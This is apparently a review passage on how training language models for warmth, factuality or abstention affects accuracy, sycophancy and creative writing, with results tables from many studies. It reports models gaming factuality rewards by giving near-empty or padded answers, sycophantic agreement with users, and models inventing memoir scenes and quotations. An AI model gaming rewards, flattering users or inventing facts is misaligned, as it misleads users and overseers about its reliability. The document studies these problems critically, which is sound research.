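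In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, training for empathy may have reduced factual recall. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to make the small Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic. Its score for answers to mental-health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29. Its math and TruthfulQA scores did not change. This was a single run without a comparison model trained for a different reward, so it has the same weakness they criticize in the Nature study.

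An experiment that could decide the matter would combine the two designs:

1. One model writes neutral, warm and cold replies to the same conversations, with the same facts and similar lengths.
2. Researchers train small and large models on each version several times, with identical settings.
3. The models answer open questions, with and without sadness and with and without a wrong belief.
4. Judges score wrong answers, abstentions and replies that never address the question separately.

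If warm and neutral training produced the same error rates, the reply would be right. If the warm models made more errors, the difference would be due to warmth rather than to other effects of training. Repeating the experiment with matched data would show whether developers can avoid those extra errors.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports a weaker version of claim (b), that some ways of training a model to be warm raise its error rate, particularly with upset or mistaken users. The Nature study's average increase of about 7 points may partly reflect general damage to the model, and warm training on well-matched data can leave scores on factual tests almost unchanged.

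### Warmth only where the user needs it

Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B. The table shows five of them. "Minimal" bans emotional language, and "extreme" makes emotional connection the highest priority. "Warm everywhere", taken from the Nature study, calls for the casual tone of a close friend. "Selective" calls for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones, and "accuracy first" allows warmth as long as it never changes an answer. A model judge scored responses to mental-health questions for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

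| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Empathy | Llama 8B: TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.732 | 0.820 | 3.67 | 0.664 | 0.743 | 3.47 |
| Extreme | 0.720 | 0.811 | 4.73 | 0.702 | 0.677 | 4.69 |
| Warm everywhere | 0.620 | 0.809 | 4.34 | 0.692 | 0.579 | 4.67 |
| Selective | 0.746 | 0.833 | 3.35 | 0.696 | 0.795 | 3.64 |
| Accuracy first | 0.730 | 0.853 | 3.79 | 0.680 | 0.799 | 3.78 |

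Making GPT-4o-mini warm everywhere lowered its TriviaQA score from 0.732 to 0.620, while making it warm selectively raised the score slightly. The amount of warmth can't explain the drop, because the extreme prompt produced more empathy but lowered the score by only 0.012. The friend prompt's casual phrasing may have caused many of the lost points by making answers fail the exact-match rule.

Llama showed a different pattern. Its TriviaQA score rose with every warm prompt, but the prompt that asked for warmth everywhere lowered its TruthfulQA score from 0.743 to 0.579 and halved its score on a test of medical reasoning. Exact-match scoring can't explain the TruthfulQA drop, because the model only had to choose between two options.

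Selective warmth protected accuracy in both models, but GPT-4o-mini over-applied the instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth and became less empathetic than with the minimal prompt, even on mental-health questions. The accuracy-first prompt produced slightly more empathy than the minimal one in both models and improved TruthfulQA scores, but it produced much less warmth than the extreme prompt.

None of the prompts did much to reduce agreement with users' opinions. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Most of the questions, which covered politics, philosophy and research, have no agreed answer, so a model can be extremely agreeable on this test without making a factual error.

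### Sycophancy and empathy in 2026 models

The models in both studies are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer models mostly measure sycophancy and don't involve training the models to be warmer.

*FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from empathy in conversations with eight models. A system prompt that told the models to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic but worse at what the test calls calibrated validation, which roughly means giving users the acknowledgment their situation deserves. The failure rate on calibrated validation rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

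A gentler prompt that explicitly allowed warmth did not fully solve the problem. In a test on a smaller set of scenarios, two of four models still failed more often with it. Current models also have difficulty correcting someone's facts while acknowledging their feelings, at least when the prompt stresses accuracy, so GPT-4o-mini's excessive coldness under the selective prompt was not just a result of its being an old, small model.

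A model can become more emotionally aligned with a user without giving up its independent judgment. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine leading models information about the user, such as personality traits and preferences. This increased the models' emotional alignment with the user, but whether they also gave up their own judgment depended on their role.

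Sycophancy in real use seems to concentrate on personal subjects. Anthropic, in a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Praise for someone's decision to leave a job may be bad advice, but it usually contains no checkable claim. The model makes a factual error when it supports that praise with a false claim, such as an invented statistic about how quickly people find new work.

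## Methods that reduce hallucination, and what they do to creativity

If a model needs to hallucinate to write well, reducing its hallucination should make its creative work worse. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's stories or programs before and after applying a method meant to make it more factual. Some of these methods change only how a trained model produces its answer, while others train the model further.

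### Three methods that leave the model unchanged

Chain of Verification makes a model check its own draft:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the draft.
3. It answers those questions and lists the changes they call for.
4. It rewrites the draft.

If a draft biography says Marie Curie was born in Paris, asking the model directly where she was born may produce the right answer, Warsaw, and the rewrite can then correct the error. The method fails if the model repeats the error when asked.

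DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes the probabilities from which the program draws each token. Like He and colleagues' experiment, it uses predictions from earlier layers as well as the last. At each step, DoLa finds the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's. This favors tokens that gained probability between the two layers.

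DoLa subtracts an early layer's log probabilities from the last layer's, which is the same as dividing the probabilities. Suppose the last layer gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40% as the capital of Australia, and an early layer gives them 30% and 5%. Sydney's ratio is 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, and Canberra's is 0.40/0.05, or 8. If these are the only candidates, Canberra's probability rises to 8/9.5, or 84%. DoLa excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, because a nonsense token that rose from almost nothing to slightly more could otherwise have the highest ratio.

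The third method is retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory alone. Web search, one form of retrieval, halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in the HalluHard conversations.

### Testing the methods on programs and stories

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to five open models: Llama with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. They expected all three methods to suppress creativity, since unusual associations can look like hallucinations. They measured two kinds of creativity distinguished in psychology, convergent (solving a problem correctly within its limits) and divergent (producing different ideas).

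NeoCoder, the programming test, has 199 competition problems with about 30 human solutions each. The model solves each problem under a growing list of up to five constraints that ban particular techniques, such as loops. A model judge lists the techniques in each solution. The two scores are:

- Convergent creativity = solutions that pass every test and use no banned technique / all solutions
- Divergent creativity = average over solutions of (techniques that no human solution used / all techniques used)

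A program with four techniques, one of which appears in none of the human solutions, therefore has a divergent score of 0.25.

CS4, the story test, combines 50 story instructions with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. GPT-4 first writes a story from the instruction alone, and the model under test revises it to meet the constraints. The scores are:

- Convergent creativity = coherence × share of constraints met
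- Divergent creativity = product, for n = 2, 3 and 4, of (distinct n-word sequences / all n-word sequences)

Banerjee and colleagues ran each test three times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They tested only the two smaller Llama models and Mistral on stories, and left retrieval out of that test because there was no obvious collection of documents to search.

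None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. The next table shows the relative change in divergent creativity compared with the same model without the method, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 would count as 12.5%. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints, and dashes mark combinations that the researchers did not test or did not report numbers for.

| Model | Verification, programs | DoLa, programs | Retrieval, programs | Verification, stories | DoLa, stories |
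|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5 | −2.5 to −1 | −3 to +1.5 | +5 to +8 | about −8 |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | as low as −5 | +5 to +8 | −3 to −2 |
| Llama 70B | — | −1 to −0.5 | up to +3 | — | — |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2 | −2.5 to +3 | −2.5 to +2.5 | about +2 | −3 to −2 |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | — | — |

Chain of Verification mostly raised divergent creativity and DoLa mostly lowered it, while retrieval had no consistent effect. The largest changes, both increases and decreases, were in the 1-billion-parameter model, and most other changes were a few percent.

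Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft stops a model from settling on its first idea. They did not isolate the cause, and asking for a second draft might have the same effect. The weak result for retrieval may come from the documents they chose. The problems were presented as short stories, while the collection contained coding tutorials, software documentation and other programming material, so the three passages added to each prompt were often of little use.

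### Early layers and creativity

To find out why DoLa lowered divergent creativity, Banerjee and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes had to predict from a partial NeoCoder solution whether the model would use a technique missing from the human solutions. They tended to predict this best from early layers, which are also the layers DoLa subtracts.

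The researchers then modified DoLa to amplify the five layers most strongly linked to creativity and suppress the five with the weakest link. This raised divergent creativity in the Llama and Qwen-Coder models without reducing convergent creativity, though they tested the modification on stories only with Llama 8B. The modification worked for Qwen-Coder when the probes were trained on that model's own solutions, but probes trained on Llama's solutions had no effect.

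This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the layers changed the output. It also fits He and colleagues' finding that the last layer isn't always the best source of varied correct answers. But DoLa's cutoff for unlikely tokens could explain part of the original drop, since the ordinary runs drew from the whole vocabulary, including rare words that would add new word sequences to a story. The cutoff can't be the deciding factor, though, because the modified version kept it and still gained.

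### What the scores leave out

Despite its title, the paper reports no hallucination score and therefore doesn't show whether Chain of Verification, DoLa or retrieval made these models more factual on these tasks. A method could have changed a story's vocabulary without removing any false statements, so the results can't show how much creativity changes as errors fall.

The divergent scores also measure creativity narrowly. The CS4 score counts repeated wording only within a single story, so a model that wrote the same story ten times could get a high score each time. Longer texts tend to repeat more word sequences, so a method that shortened the stories could raise the score without making them more inventive.

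NeoCoder's divergent score ignores correctness, so a program that fails every test still earns credit for an unusual technique. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both creativity tests for rewarding novelty without checking whether the prompt permits it. A call to a software function that doesn't exist can then score the same as a clever repair that uses only the available tools. A method that removes invented functions may therefore appear to reduce creativity on such a test.

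An earlier paper, *REAL Sampling* (2024), tests a method for drawing tokens that aims to make text more factual. It reports that GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the method's continuations of 500 very short stories about level with those from ordinary top-p sampling. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards and the stories are only a few sentences long, but the result gives no sign that the method made the writing worse.

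### How a model can become more precise by saying less

Training for factuality changes the model itself, so it can have broader side effects. A typical method splits a long answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and rewards the model according to the results. The simplest reward is precision:

- Precision = supported claims / all claims

An answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 67%, while an answer with one supported claim and no others has a precision of 100% but contains far less information. The model can therefore score higher by leaving claims out.

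Researchers guard against this by also measuring recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines recall as the share of all relevant true facts that the answer includes, and proposes a training goal that rewards recall and precision together. Most questions have no complete list of relevant facts, so VeriScore, a common scoring program, estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a typical number of claims, K, and capping the result at 1. It then takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K set to 20, the longer answer above scores 80% and the one-claim answer scores 9.5%.

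FAITH, a method that rewards short answers to factual questions, can make a model say far less. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B and then asked the model for biographies. The average number of claims fell from 27.6 to 0.6, because the model often answered with a single word. Measuring only precision would have missed this loss, since precision rose slightly, from 35% to 37%, while recall fell from 47% to 2%.

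### Rewards that protect detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent such losses with a reward of three parts. If F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, then

- Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. Even the precision term discourages one-claim answers, because one correct claim earns 1/2 and 50 correct claims earn 50/51.

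They included the third term because a model can also add true but useless claims. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on six tests of long factual answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

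| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term produced the highest precision, but GPT-4o, which judged the answers, preferred them much less often. With precision and relevance, the model made fewer errors, gave more correct facts and won slightly more than half of its comparisons. So at least for factual writing, greater reliability doesn't have to make answers less useful. But the study had no human judges, and GPT-4o's preferences are only a rough guide to what readers want.

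*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents found by a search, and 0 otherwise. After this training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, the model's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9 after training with the all-or-nothing reward. Training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward can also fail, because a very short answer is unlikely to contradict anything. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the answers became too short and AlpacaEval scores fell.

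They also trained a version only to score well on overall quality, as rated by a model judge. Its average error rate in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The judge gave detail more weight than accuracy, and when the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, its score rose by only 0.1 points on a 10-point scale. This offers limited support for claim (b), that training a model to be more expressive increases its errors, though general answer quality differs from good creative writing.

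Independent tests are less encouraging. When Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published factuality methods, none made it substantially more factual. They also repeated the original experiment for one of the five, FLAME, and confirmed that it improved factuality, but not that it did so without reducing helpfulness. The FLAME model won 37.7% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary methods, compared with the published 51.2%.

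The retest was not fair to every method. Amatya and colleagues gave Chen and Kulikov's method about a tenth of its original training and had to replace parts of FLAME that its developers never released. But the results show that the gains depend on details of the training and scoring. The team found that about two-fifths of the long answers contained true claims that did not address the request, and this padding raises a score that counts supported claims.

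### Training a model to abstain

For short questions, developers can reward a model for saying "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximizes this reward should guess whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. TruthRL instead gives 1, 0 and −1, like the net score on AA-Omniscience. *TIAR* (2026) points out that abstaining then has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

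A low error count can again hide how little the model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models:

| | Questions answered | Answers that are correct | Correct, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 99% | 4.95% | 0.05% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 72% | 8% |

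A model that makes far more errors than another might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the risk of each method (the share of its answers that are wrong) at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

Amatya and colleagues tested FLAME on SimpleQA. After training, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. But it abstained on more questions (85.1%, up from 81.2%) and got slightly fewer right overall (3.2%, down from 3.4%).

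Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL, the main example in their tests, made fewer errors than an external filter that withheld low-confidence answers from the model without this training. TruthRL did better because it gave better answers, not because it made better decisions about when to abstain. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for the best filter. At the same coverage, training a model only for accuracy and then adding a filter gave an average risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three kinds of abstention training.

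An external filter also gives developers more control. Zhang and colleagues report that changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining hardly altered how often the model answered, although *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that such changes gave effective control. With a filter, a developer can raise the threshold for medical questions and turn the filter off for poems without changing how the model writes.

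Long answers need a finer method than abstention, because refusing a whole answer also discards its correct claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Only Say What You Know* that abstention training cut Qwen3-8B's combined precision-and-recall score from 65.6 to 30.2. They instead taught the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable steps. This raised the score to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6.

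GPT-5 made the training examples by removing or softening the unreliable content in existing answers while keeping their structure and style. In a sample of 1,000, the average share of supported claims rose from 68% to 80%. An editor can evidently remove many errors without rewriting everything else, although Luo and colleagues tested factual answers, not stories.

### Creative writing before and after training

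*Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of the side effects of this later training rarely look at creative writing. *HARPO* (2026), by Yu, Jiang and colleagues from Huawei, is an exception. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with different rewards and tested its creative writing before and after. They measured hallucination by having the model summarize 831 documents from Vectara's leaderboard, and tested writing with the 250 creative requests in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers. Higher scores are better in the last two columns.

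| Training | Summaries with a hallucination | Creative writing | Hard general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Against hallucination only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| For writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The second and third rows look like the trade-off many people expect. Training against hallucination cut the creative-writing score by 43%, and training for writing more than tripled the share of summaries with a hallucination.

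The model's score for general requests fell by 53% after training against hallucination, more than its score for creative writing did. The training seems to have made the model worse at open-ended requests of all kinds, rather than removing something that only creativity needs. The model learned to give short, cautious answers, which suit a summary but not a story. Training for writing had the opposite effect, and the model's increasingly long answers gave it more chances to add unsupported claims. However, its hallucination rate on a separate test of questions about documents fell from 3.29% to 2.66% after this training.

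HARPO improved all three scores in the table by adding a reward for good writing only when a reward model detects no hallucination in the answer. Suppose a dull but faithful summary earns 1 for faithfulness and 0 for writing, while a well-written one with false statements in a tenth of its text earns −0.1 for faithfulness and 1 for writing. Averaging the rewards gives 0.5 and 0.45, so good prose almost makes up for the errors. Under HARPO, the summaries earn 1 and −0.1.

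The order of training also mattered. HARPO starts with 95% creative requests and gradually reduces them to 5%. When Yu and colleagues reversed the order, the creative writing score rose further, to 34.30, but 9.64% of summaries contained a hallucination, more than before training. So there was still a trade-off between training methods, even though the original model could be improved on both measures.

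HARPO also improved both scores in four other Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the hallucination rate fell from 4.93% to 1.56% and the writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the writing score rose from 2.33 to 2.66, a gain equivalent to less than one request in 250.

Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they used the same reward model to guide the training and measure hallucination rates, so some of the improvement may come from learning to score well with that model. The reward model had also learned to score writing from Arena-Hard, the benchmark used to test creative writing. This overlap could inflate HARPO's gains in writing, but it can't easily explain the decline in writing after training against hallucination alone, which used no writing reward. Yu and colleagues also did not measure whether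 any of the training made the model's stories more alike.

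## Telling a true story well: biography, memoir and history

Most of the experiments so far tested creativity and accuracy on separate tasks, such as writing a story and summarizing a document, but a eulogy, a biography or a popular history has to be moving and true in the same sentences.

A vivid scene needs a place, a gesture and perhaps a line of dialogue, and the record often lacks them. Suppose a family's notes for a eulogy say only that their mother taught chemistry for 31 years and that her students loved her. A human writer could phone a former student for a story. A chatbot that has only the notes must either leave the scene out or invent one, and a request for a moving speech encourages invention. Instructions can encourage it further. *GuideLLM* (2025), which studies interviews led by a language model, includes a prompt for an autobiography chapter with "memorable anecdotes, vivid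 descriptions", although the model's only source is the interview.

Smooth prose also makes invented material harder to catch. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a nonfiction book about AI and truth that went on sale with 26 faulty quotations. Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and concluded that it had "fixed" some of the quotations. The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Dead links and quotations without a source were easy to spot, but some errors survived because they read smoothly, including words that the journalist Kara Swisher never said.

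Praise from critics doesn't show that a memoir is true either. In an essay for Fortune (2026), a writer who used AI to write a memoir recalls promising on its first page to "lie, cheat, and steal". The book won a 2026 Benjamin Franklin Award and scored 9.5 out of 10 in another competition, but readers complained that they felt scammed.

### Do false answers read more like stories?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that hallucination comes partly from a tendency to tell stories. They suggest that when a model lacks information, it fills the gap with a consistent narrative, much as people do when they reconstruct a memory. They think this tendency could be useful, because stories help people communicate and make sense of events.

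To measure how story-like a text is, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or non-stories. The classifier's estimated probability that a text is a story, from 0 to 1, is the text's narrativity. They applied it to three sets of dialogue:

- *FaithDial* (2022) builds on conversations in which one crowdworker had a Wikipedia passage to draw on. It includes labels for the original replies and corrected versions of them.
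- BEGIN is a smaller set with expert labels, which mixes human replies with those of three early models, including GPT-2.
- *HaluEval* (2023) pairs true replies with false ones that ChatGPT wrote on request.

| Dialogue set | Narrativity, hallucinated | Narrativity, truthful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FaithDial* | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.102 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.097 |
| *HaluEval* | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.017 |

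If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated reply in the first two sets would be more story-like than a random truthful one about 65% of the time. In HaluEval the figure is about 53%, close to chance. In the researchers' regression, which counts partly hallucinated replies as hallucinations, the predicted chance of a hallucination rises from 59% at the lowest possible narrativity to 73% at the highest.

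So hallucination and storytelling occur together in these data, but the labels may explain much of the link. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) describes the labeling scheme behind the first two sets, which counts personal opinions, feelings and experiences as hallucinations if the passage doesn't support them, even if they are true. Suppose a worker with a passage about golden retrievers adds, "We had one when I was little." That counts as a hallucination under the scheme, and a classifier trained to find stories will probably give it a high score for storytelling. Just over half of the hallucinations in the original Wikipedia conversations were personal disclosures of this broad kind.

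The gap almost disappears with HaluEval's false replies, which don't depend on that scheme. But ChatGPT wrote those replies under instructions to sound plausible and be wrong, so they may differ from a model's spontaneous mistakes. The FaithDial replies are even weaker evidence about models, because people wrote them.

Sui and colleagues found that more story-like replies were also slightly more coherent, but they do not claim that narrative produces the coherence. A 2026 review, *The Storyteller in the Model*, still treats the idea that models have built-in narrative habits as a hypothesis. A direct test would have one model present the same facts as a story and as a plain account, then compare the share of false claims in each.

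The corrections in FaithDial suggest that faithful writing needn't be dull. Workers rewrote 84.7% of the informed speaker's replies to make them stick to the source passage, and in a check of 500 examples, 94.4% were faithful. Over a third of the faithful replies asked a follow-up question, and a similar share gave an opinion the passage supported. However, the corrected replies were less narrative than the originals.

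The models of the time did this less well. Dziri and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to avoid personal talk and stay close to the source. It hallucinated in 36% of its replies on the Wikipedia conversations, compared with 81% for GPT-2. Another 42% were faithful to the source but didn't suit the conversation, and most of those copied large parts of the passage.

### An AI-written autobiography checked against the record

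In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked 366 AI-written diary entries about the author's own life. ChatGPT models had drafted most or all of them in 2025 for a gift book with an entry for each day of the year. As far as the surviving files show, the models received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. They did not receive the author's records.

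An AI auditor then compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, a large collection of Renze's writing and talks, and other sources.

| Result | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real people or places, but no support for the scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| No connection to the record | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts a claim | 19 | 5.2% |

In the headline result, 96.7% of the entries failed verification, which means only that the auditor could not confirm the scene. Some of those scenes may have happened without anyone writing them down. Only the 19 contradicted entries are demonstrably false.

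The confirmed scenes were mostly well-known parts of Renze's career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. The false ones included a trip to Disney World with children who don't exist, a voyage across the ocean and a first keynote speech in Antarctica. Several of these inventions appeared in more than one entry. They resemble real facts about Renze, who had lived on a sailboat in Mexico and in a motorhome at Disney World.

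Two further AI raters each checked a sample of 60 entries and found failure rates of 96.7% and 98.3%. The raters and the auditor agreed less about the type of failure. For example, one entry said that Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote, and the record confirms the job but not the hours. The auditor found no connection to the record, while both raters saw a real setting with an invented detail. The share of entries in this second category, "real people in invented scenes", ranged from 43% to 82% across the three ratings, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

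Renze then had newer models write entries for the same 60 days from the same kind of inputs. None of the 60 scenes by GPT-5.4 or the 60 by Claude Sonnet 5 passed. The template called for an anecdote, but neither model could know what had happened in a private person's life. The result therefore shows how readily models invent a scene on request, not how often they misstate the facts of a life they know something about.

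In another run, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from Renze's writings, with instructions to use only supported material and to say when it didn't know. Ten scenes passed and 50 failed, a failure rate of 83.3%. That is a real improvement, but two features of the test make the remaining failures hard to interpret:

- The model saw only six excerpts of three lines each. A program chose them by matching words in the day's quotation, so a quotation about patience might bring up passages that contain the word but describe no suitable event.
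- The raters had to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing they could check. An entry that offered a reflection and honestly left out the anecdote would have failed too.

The second rule matters because 24 of the 50 failures were in the unverified category. In some of these, the model may have been showing restraint, as instructed. A fairer test would give the model a full set of relevant records and count abstentions separately.

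AI tools can hallucinate even when they work from good records. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on the same documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, ChatGPT in 6 of 15, and Gemini in 4 of 10. The samples are tiny, but the choice of tool seems to matter as well as the documents.

An account can also get the events right but misrepresent how they felt. *StorySage* (2025) interviews people and writes their autobiographies from what they say. In simulations, it included nearly all of their memories but tended to frame them positively, which its developers attribute to the preference training of GPT-4o, the underlying model. If a memoir makes a bitter divorce sound like a growth experience, its subject could call it untrue even if every date and quotation is accurate.

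When a day has no confirmed story, Renze's remedy is to keep the reflection, drop the scene, and search the wider record for true anecdotes to use instead. Historians often can't find such anecdotes because nobody recorded the lives they want to describe.

### Filling gaps in the archive

Archives of the Atlantic slave trade preserve much about traders and little about the people they enslaved. To write about those people, the scholar Saidiya Hartman developed critical fabulation, a method that uses the surviving fragments to tell stories about what might have happened, without presenting the speculation as fact. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models could help by proposing several accounts that fit the evidence.

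They tested the idea by hiding events that the record does contain:

1. They took a collection of Black writing from the early 1700s to the present and removed documents that appeared in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models.
2. They found 156 people who were rare or absent in that training data. OpenAI's o3 turned the documents about each person into a timeline of one-sentence events, typically about six.
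3. They removed one event and asked a model to fill the gap, given the other events and a range of dates. In half of the tests, they also told it what type of event was missing.
4. A program compared the answer with the missing event and counted it as correct if the two were similar enough. One person's judgments on a sample set the threshold.

GPT-5-chat did best, scoring 51.0% on the basic prompt and 59.7% with its best prompt plus the hint about the type of event. Most of the 18 models stayed below 50%. Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. OLMo 2 7B scored 58.8% with one prompt and 24.5% with another.

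The standard for a "correct" answer is lenient because the comparison emphasizes the structure of an event over its topic, so a sentence that gives the wrong town might still pass. Even by this standard, about four in ten proposals did not resemble what happened (59.7% were correct). The proposals may be useful to a historian who wants leads to investigate, but the error rate would be far too high for a biography that presented them as fact.

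The models did best on a person's roles, such as a job or position (44.8% on average), and worst on thoughts, opinions and changes of mind (24.9%). This is a problem for biography, because a person's inner life helps make a scene vivid. A diary or letter may be the only evidence of what someone thought, and a model can't easily guess it from the surrounding events.

Sui and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that prompts designed to encourage hallucination improve performance. For GPT-5-chat, several prompts meant to elicit more creative or freer answers raised the score by a few points, which suggests that looser guessing can help a model find a plausible event. But a prompt from HaluEval, the benchmark that asks for plausible falsehoods, lowered every model's score, and GPT-5-chat fell from 51.0% to 35.9%. One model, Phi-4, often refused to follow that prompt.

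The case for controlled invention therefore depends on keeping imagination within the evidence and telling readers which parts are imagined, not on error being valuable. A proposal labeled as speculation is not a hallucination, but it becomes a fabrication if an editor removes the label.

### Keeping a novel's facts straight

Fiction can depart from the historical record, but a story still establishes facts that later passages can contradict. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models stay consistent with those facts. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looks for passages that contradict each other and quotes both as evidence. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on the identity card.

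Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is a density:

- Error density = contradictions / (words / 10,000)

The next table shows averages for six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
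| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Error density only partly corrects for this difference. *ConWriter* (2026), which tests a later system on the same benchmark, warns that a model can look more consistent than it is if its stories are much shorter than requested. A short story has fewer earlier facts to contradict.

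The true error rates are probably higher. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the checker found 55%. Two professional web novelists found only about 14% on average, but they read all 200 stories within two days for a dollar each, so a careful editor would probably do better. The checker can also be too strict, because it doesn't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as a twist that overturns what the reader believed.

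Consistency doesn't rise or fall with creative writing rank. Arena's voters rank GPT-5 163rd for creative writing, far below Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 contradicted itself less. Kimi K2, whose versions rank about as low as GPT-5, had more than ten times GPT-5's error density.

A model can also be consistent without recalling facts reliably, since GPT-5 often guessed wrong on AA-Omniscience. In a story, as in a summary, the facts a model needs to stay consistent are already in the text. A novelist and a biographer may therefore need different models, even if both want good prose and few mistakes.

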